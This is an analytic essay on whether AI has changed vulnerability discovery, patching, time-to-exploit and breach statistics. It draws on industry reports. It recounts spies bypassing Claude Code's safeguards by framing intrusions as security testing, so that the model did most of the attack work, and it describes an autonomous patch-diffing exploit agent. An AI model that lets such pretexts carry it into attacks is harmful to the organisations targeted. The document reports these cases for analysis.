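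### How much defenders have gained

Besides looking for flaws in code, companies use AI to monitor their networks, where it can sort alerts, group those that belong to the same intrusion and suggest a response. There is little public evidence on how well this works. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after someone had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Better code is unlikely to have prevented this deception. But this is a single success chosen by the company that sells the model, and it doesn't show how many frauds the system misses or how many honest payments it delays.

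AI has helped find many more flaws, and this gain is well documented. Repairs have clearly increased at Mozilla, which fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025, if the monthly figures are typical. This is good evidence that AI can help defenders in practice as well as in tests. Open-source projects that depend on volunteers have also made more repairs, but their backlog has grown faster. Many of the waiting reports are probably minor, so the backlog overstates the danger, but someone still has to read them to find the serious ones.

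Even the repair counts measure only the fixes developers have released, not those users have installed. Firefox updates itself on most computers, so most of its users probably received April's fixes within weeks. curl is also built into cars, televisions and game consoles. In October Stenberg prepared 55 patches so that three older versions of curl would get the latest fixes too (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026*), but a television gets them only if its maker passes them on.

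## Records of attacks and of how fast flaws are exploited

A television with an old version of curl puts its owner at risk only if somebody attacks it. Records of real attacks show how often and how quickly attackers exploit flaws in such software. They show less about the role of AI, because a break-in by an AI model can look exactly like one by a person.

### How investigators recognised AI in three attacks

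In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that spies had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had got into a few of them. The spies got around the model's safeguards by presenting the attacks to it as legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made only a few decisions in each attack. The model's reports sometimes included passwords that did not work. Anthropic had records of the sessions, which are about the best evidence of AI use an investigator can get. It blamed a group backed by the Chinese state but published little evidence for that, so outsiders cannot easily check the claim.

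Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed criminals had developed with AI. The flaw, announced in May, was in a popular open-source tool for managing computers and let someone with a valid password bypass two-factor authentication. Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit, because the script had a textbook layout, many explanatory comments and an apparently hallucinated severity score.

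These clues are good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model for the code. Google adds that the flaw came from a mistaken assumption about what to trust, which models detect more easily than fuzzers do because it causes no crash. But people find such mistakes too. The criminals planned to attack many victims at once, but SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that their own errors probably interfered with the plan.

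In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported finding a fully automatic attack system. The program, called exploit_agent, was connected to several language models and was on a server that its operator had left exposed. According to Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, it continuously compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch. When it identified a likely flaw, it wrote an exploit and ran it. Two months earlier, Google had not yet seen attackers use such a system on real targets.

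The evidence of AI use is strong in this case, because the investigators had the program's settings. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) quotes a comment in the settings that calls the program a "pilot". The same server held data stolen from victims, but it also held ordinary password-guessing tools, so the data alone does not show that the automatic exploits worked. Google's analyst Kelli Vanderlee told Information Age that the attackers had used models to get into organisations (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, 2026). The comments were in Russian, which suggests that the operator spoke Russian but does little to identify them.

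Investigators caught all three groups in ways that a more careful attacker could have avoided. Spies can run a model on their own computers, and criminals can delete a script's comments or secure their server, so the known cases are a minimum. Google and Anthropic sell security products and benefit from the publicity of reporting a "first", which is a reason to check their conclusions rather than dismiss them.

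Some attackers now use AI routinely. The FBI warned in November 2026 that attackers had been using ARTEX, an open-source AI tool for security testing, against banks, hospitals and governments since at least August. Such tools are fast, but Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that they leave obvious traces even when they succeed. These traces may help organisations that have someone watching their networks.

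The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large international group of experts, found that AI has mostly sped up or scaled up known methods of attack. Google's November findings support this. Attackers still used stolen passwords and unpatched systems, and Google considered only the speed and scale of the attacks new. However, investigators recognise known methods more easily than new ones, so they may have missed some new methods.

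### Why a patch helps attackers

An open-source patch shows anyone who reads it where the fault was, as the caption library's did. If a company publishes only the finished program, an attacker can compare the old and new files with tools that match the unchanged parts and list what differs. The attacker then works out which input the new version handles safely and the old one does not.

This work suits a language model because the material is limited and the attacker can test each attempt on a private copy of the old version. By contrast, someone looking for a zero-day may have to search a whole program without knowing whether it contains anything useful. According to Riley, Google therefore thinks attackers may find it more efficient to use models on n-days than on zero-days.

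The danger may now be greatest just after a patch comes out, especially for users who update late, like the online shop. If a maintainer puts the fix in the project's public code a week before releasing it, attackers also have that week to exploit the flaw against users who update as soon as the release comes out.

Private disclosure periods therefore lose most of their value once a patch is public. A shorter deadline gives others less time to find the flaw, but it does not make the shop install the patch sooner.

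AI therefore increases both the benefit and the harm of disclosure in Rescorla's break-even condition. Disclosure is more valuable because attackers are more likely to find an unpublished flaw themselves, but attackers can also do more harm to people who patch late. Earlier disclosure is better only if the added benefit is larger than the added harm, or if users patch faster.

### Google's count of disclosed and exploited flaws

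Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 2026) is the most detailed attempt so far to see whether AI has changed these numbers. It covers January 2025 to August 2026. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August.

The danger has risen less than the number of disclosed flaws. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ меняет поиск уязвимостей*, reports that about 5,000 of the year's CVEs mentioned the Linux kernel, partly because some open-source projects now assign CVE numbers automatically. Google knew of none that had been exploited as a zero-day. Across all software, attackers had exploited only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

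Even so, the number of exploited flaws rose considerably:

| Flaws that attackers exploited | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 127 | 141 |
| Average per month | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days per month | 8 | 11 |
| Rated high risk by Google | 28 | 75 |
| Rated lower | 99 | 66 |

The last row, calculated from the two totals, is 8.25 a month in both periods, so the whole increase was in flaws that Google rated high risk. Attackers may have become better at choosing and exploiting serious flaws, but they also had more to choose from, because disclosures of high-risk flaws rose from 131 in January to 350 in August. If Google's analysts sometimes raised a flaw's rating after an attack, the shift would look larger than it was.

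Google attributes most of the growth to n-days. Subtracting the zero-days leaves roughly three exploited n-days a month in 2025 and seven in 2026. But based on these rounded averages, n-days account for only about half to three fifths of the increase. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, also reports 22 zero-days in August. Without that month, the zero-day average for 2026 would be between nine and ten, not far above 2025. August could be the start of a new trend or an unusual month.

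### What AI finds, and whether attackers use it

CVE records have no standard field for whether AI found a flaw, so Google could only classify flaws as "likely" found by AI. Markovic (2026) notes in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that the public data misses some AI-found flaws, partly because cloud companies often repair their own services without requesting a CVE. The comparison group probably also contains some flaws that AI found but nobody identified as such, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

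Half of the flaws that AI had probably found let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26 per cent of the others. Google rated 39 per cent of these flaws low risk and 58 per cent medium risk, compared with 69 and 28 per cent of the others. The share rated high risk was nearly the same, at 4 per cent for the flaws probably found by AI and 3 per cent for the rest. In an interview for Greig (2026), in *Google*, Vanderlee defined high-risk flaws as those that attackers can exploit reliably, usually on a wide scale, without major obstacles.

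The flaws AI found were more serious mainly because fewer of them were trivial. Google thinks the difference largely reflects which software researchers choose to search with AI agents. Someone who pays for a search will usually choose important software, and a person given the same task might find a similar mix of flaws.

Attackers have exploited at least some of the flaws found by AI. An AI agent from Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that let outsiders run commands without logging in. BeyondTrust released a patch in early February 2026. Google saw one group of attackers use the flaw within four days of disclosure and five more groups within seven days. Google calls such cases an early indicator, not an established trend.

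VulnCheck's count gives little reason to think that attackers exploit flaws credited to AI unusually often. Of the 1,061 such flaws it identified, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3 per cent, about the same rate as for all flaws in the period, according to The Next Web. With only 14 cases, the true rate could easily be half or one and a half times as high. VulnCheck recorded 495 exploited flaws of all kinds in the first half of 2026, while Google recorded 141 in eight months. VulnCheck's rate is not comparable with Google's one in 431 because VulnCheck's total can include old flaws whose exploitation only became known that year.

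AI software has also become a target. Google counted more than 1,500 flaws disclosed in it during the first eight months of 2026, about half of them in programs that coordinate AI agents. Many were familiar kinds of flaws, such as a service that accepts requests without a login, but attackers can reach some of them through prompt injection. Google knew of only a handful that attackers had exploited.

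### From 63 days to minus seven

The best-known figures for time-to-exploit come from Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* gives averages of 63 days for 2018–19, 32 days for 2021–22 and 5 days for 2023. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives an average of −1 day for 2024 and an estimated −7 days for 2025.

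Most of this fall came before AI could do much of the work of exploiting flaws. The average dropped by 70 days in total, 58 of them (83 per cent) by 2023. ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022. Even Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, rarely turned known Firefox flaws into exploits. Many targets are easier to exploit than Firefox, but models from 2023 are still unlikely to explain the drop to five days.

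The average can also fall without any attacker getting faster, if zero-days make up a larger share of exploited flaws. Mandiant counts days from the release of the patch, with earlier attacks as negative numbers, as Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* explains. Suppose attackers use zero-days 30 days before the patch, on average, and n-days 60 days after it. The overall average is 6 days if 60 per cent of exploited flaws are zero-days, and −3 days if 70 per cent are.

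Zero-days did make up a larger share of exploited flaws in 2023. Of the 138 exploited flaws from that year that Mandiant analysed, 97 (70 per cent) were zero-days (matthewnichols, 2024, *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*). In earlier years, the share was closer to 60 per cent, according to TechRadar's *Attackers are getting worryingly good at exploiting zero-days, Google Mandiant says*. If investigators had become better at noticing zero-days, that would also have lowered the average time to exploit.

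A few extreme cases can also change the mean a lot. Suppose attackers use four flaws 2, 3, 5 and 10 days after the patch, and a fifth 100 days before it. The mean is −16 days, but the median is 3. The security company Rapid7 reports both the median and the mean time until CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adds a serious flaw to its list of flaws known to be under attack. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean from 61 to 28.5. These figures are higher than Mandiant's because CISA lists a flaw only after learning of an attack.

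The measured time to exploitation can vary even for a single case, depending on which event is counted. In late August 2026, attackers used two flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers, before anyone had disclosed them. Security researchers then used language models to build working exploits within a day of disclosure. Four days after disclosure, attackers launched a campaign against hundreds of organisations, using exploits that the security company GreyNoise believes they built with AI.

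| Case | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, 2023 | Patch | First known attack | Mean of 5 days |
| Mandiant, 2025 | Patch | First known attack | Mean of −7 days |
| Rapid7 | Publication | CISA's listing | Mean of 28.5 days, median of 5 |
| PaperCut | Disclosure | First known attack | Less than zero |
| PaperCut | Disclosure | Researchers' working exploit | Within 1 day |
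| PaperCut | Disclosure | Mass campaign | 4 days |

CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* notes that victims and investigators often keep the date of the first attack secret or give only the month or quarter. If an attack is dated only to a quarter, using the middle of that quarter could be wrong by six weeks, which is more than the whole change since 2023. Recent averages will also rise somewhat if attackers start using flaws from 2025 they have so far ignored.

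These averages cover only flaws known to have been exploited, which are a small minority of all flaws. Among these flaws, an average of −7 days means exploitation began a week before the patch, taking early and late cases together. It does not mean that attackers usually exploit a flaw before it is patched.

### Patching has become slower

Fast patching is still useful when time-to-exploit is negative, because more attackers usually arrive later. Help Net Security describes flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint that at least two groups exploited as zero-days and three more exploited after the patches came out. A prompt update would have protected organisations that the earlier groups had not reached.

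Organisations are getting slower at patching. In 2025 they fully fixed 26 per cent of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38 per cent the year before. These flaws are among the most urgent to fix. The figures come from Verizon's Data Breach Investigations Report, a yearly analysis of incidents from many contributors, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* adds that the median time to patch grew by 11 days.

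The share could have dropped without people doing less work. If a company had 100 of these flaws to fix one year and 150 the next, fixing 38 per cent and then 26 per cent would mean fixing 38 flaws and then 39. The same thing happens in the queueing models, where a team works as hard as before but the queue grows. Either way, attackers have more known, unfixed flaws to exploit.

The comparison with time-to-exploit is rough, because remediation time measures how long all affected organisations take to patch, while time-to-exploit measures only how soon the first attack comes. If the first attacker strikes on day 5 and half of all organisations have patched by day 40, the other half are not necessarily victims. Both trends still make things worse for organisations, though in different ways. Going by Rapid7's median, attackers seem to exploit many serious flaws within days.

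### Has the harm increased?

Until 2026, Google's counts gave little sign that attackers were exploiting more flaws. Mandiant counted 138 exploited flaws in 2023, and Google counted 127 in 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Rapid7's count of serious new flaws rose from 7 in 2022 to 71 in 2024 and 146 in 2025. This twentyfold increase is hard to reconcile with Google's flat counts, and much of it may come from how Rapid7 selects flaws. The rise to 18 a month in 2026 is clearer because the same study counted both years.

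The number of exploited flaws is also a poor measure of harm, because attackers can use one flaw against ten thousand companies and another against a single embassy. The share of breaches that begin with an exploit is a better measure, and in Verizon's 2026 report it rose from 20 to 31 per cent. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that exploits overtook stolen passwords as the most common way for breaches to begin, for the first time in the 19 years of Verizon's report.

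Capable AI probably did not cause most of this rise, because the incidents date from November 2024 to October 2025, before models such as Claude Mythos Preview existed. Verizon has suggested that attackers may already have been using AI to find and exploit more flaws. But its researchers put more blame on organisations that could not keep up with patching, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*.

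*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that exploits started 32 per cent of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, a share similar to Verizon's. But exploits have been the most common way in for six years in Mandiant's data, whereas Verizon's data show a sudden shift. Mandiant's data come from the organisations that hire it, while Verizon combines data from many contributors, so a change in who contributes could explain part of Verizon's shift.

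Both sources suggest that roughly a third of break-ins start with a software flaw. This partly supports Jen Easterly's claim that security is a software quality problem. Better code would prevent many break-ins, but most start in other ways. In Mandiant's cases, attackers got in through deceptive phone calls 11 per cent of the time and through emails 6 per cent. In another 10 per cent, they used access that somebody had gained earlier, possibly through an exploit.

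Ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, is among the most visible kinds of harm but is hard to count. Many public totals rely on websites where criminals name victims to pressure them. Victims who pay quickly may never appear there, so a total can rise because fewer victims pay. Mandiant's figures are more informative about how the attacks begin. In 2025, 30 per cent of its ransomware cases started with access from an earlier break-in, which patching does not remove. That was twice the share in 2024.

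### Why it is hard to say what AI caused

Attackers have become faster for reasons that have little to do with AI. Criminal groups often specialise, with one group breaking in and handing access to another. Kutscher reports that the median time from break-in to handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the original attack. An analyst who saw only the shorter time might wrongly attribute it to AI.

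Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches became a direct result of AI. Most successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and organisational failures. AI may still have contributed, since a model can help someone exploit a machine that should have been patched months earlier. In such a case, both the missing patch and the model may have been necessary for the intrusion.

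The increase in 2026 is more likely to be an effect of AI, because models could by then write many exploits. The rise in n-days also fits with attackers using models to read patches, though Google describes this only as possible. Defenders' use of AI could produce the same rise even if attackers used none, because its discoveries lead to more patches and published descriptions for attackers to study. For example, a defensive agent discovered the BeyondTrust flaw, and attackers soon exploited it, whether or not they used AI themselves.

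A more informative comparison would separate patches by how easily a model can read them. If attackers' use of AI has shortened time-to-exploit, the drop should be largest for open-source programs, where the exact change is public, and smaller for programs where attackers can only compare large, heavily altered files. Researchers would have to compare flaws of similar severity in similarly popular software, and exclude zero-days, because attackers exploited those before there was a patch to read.
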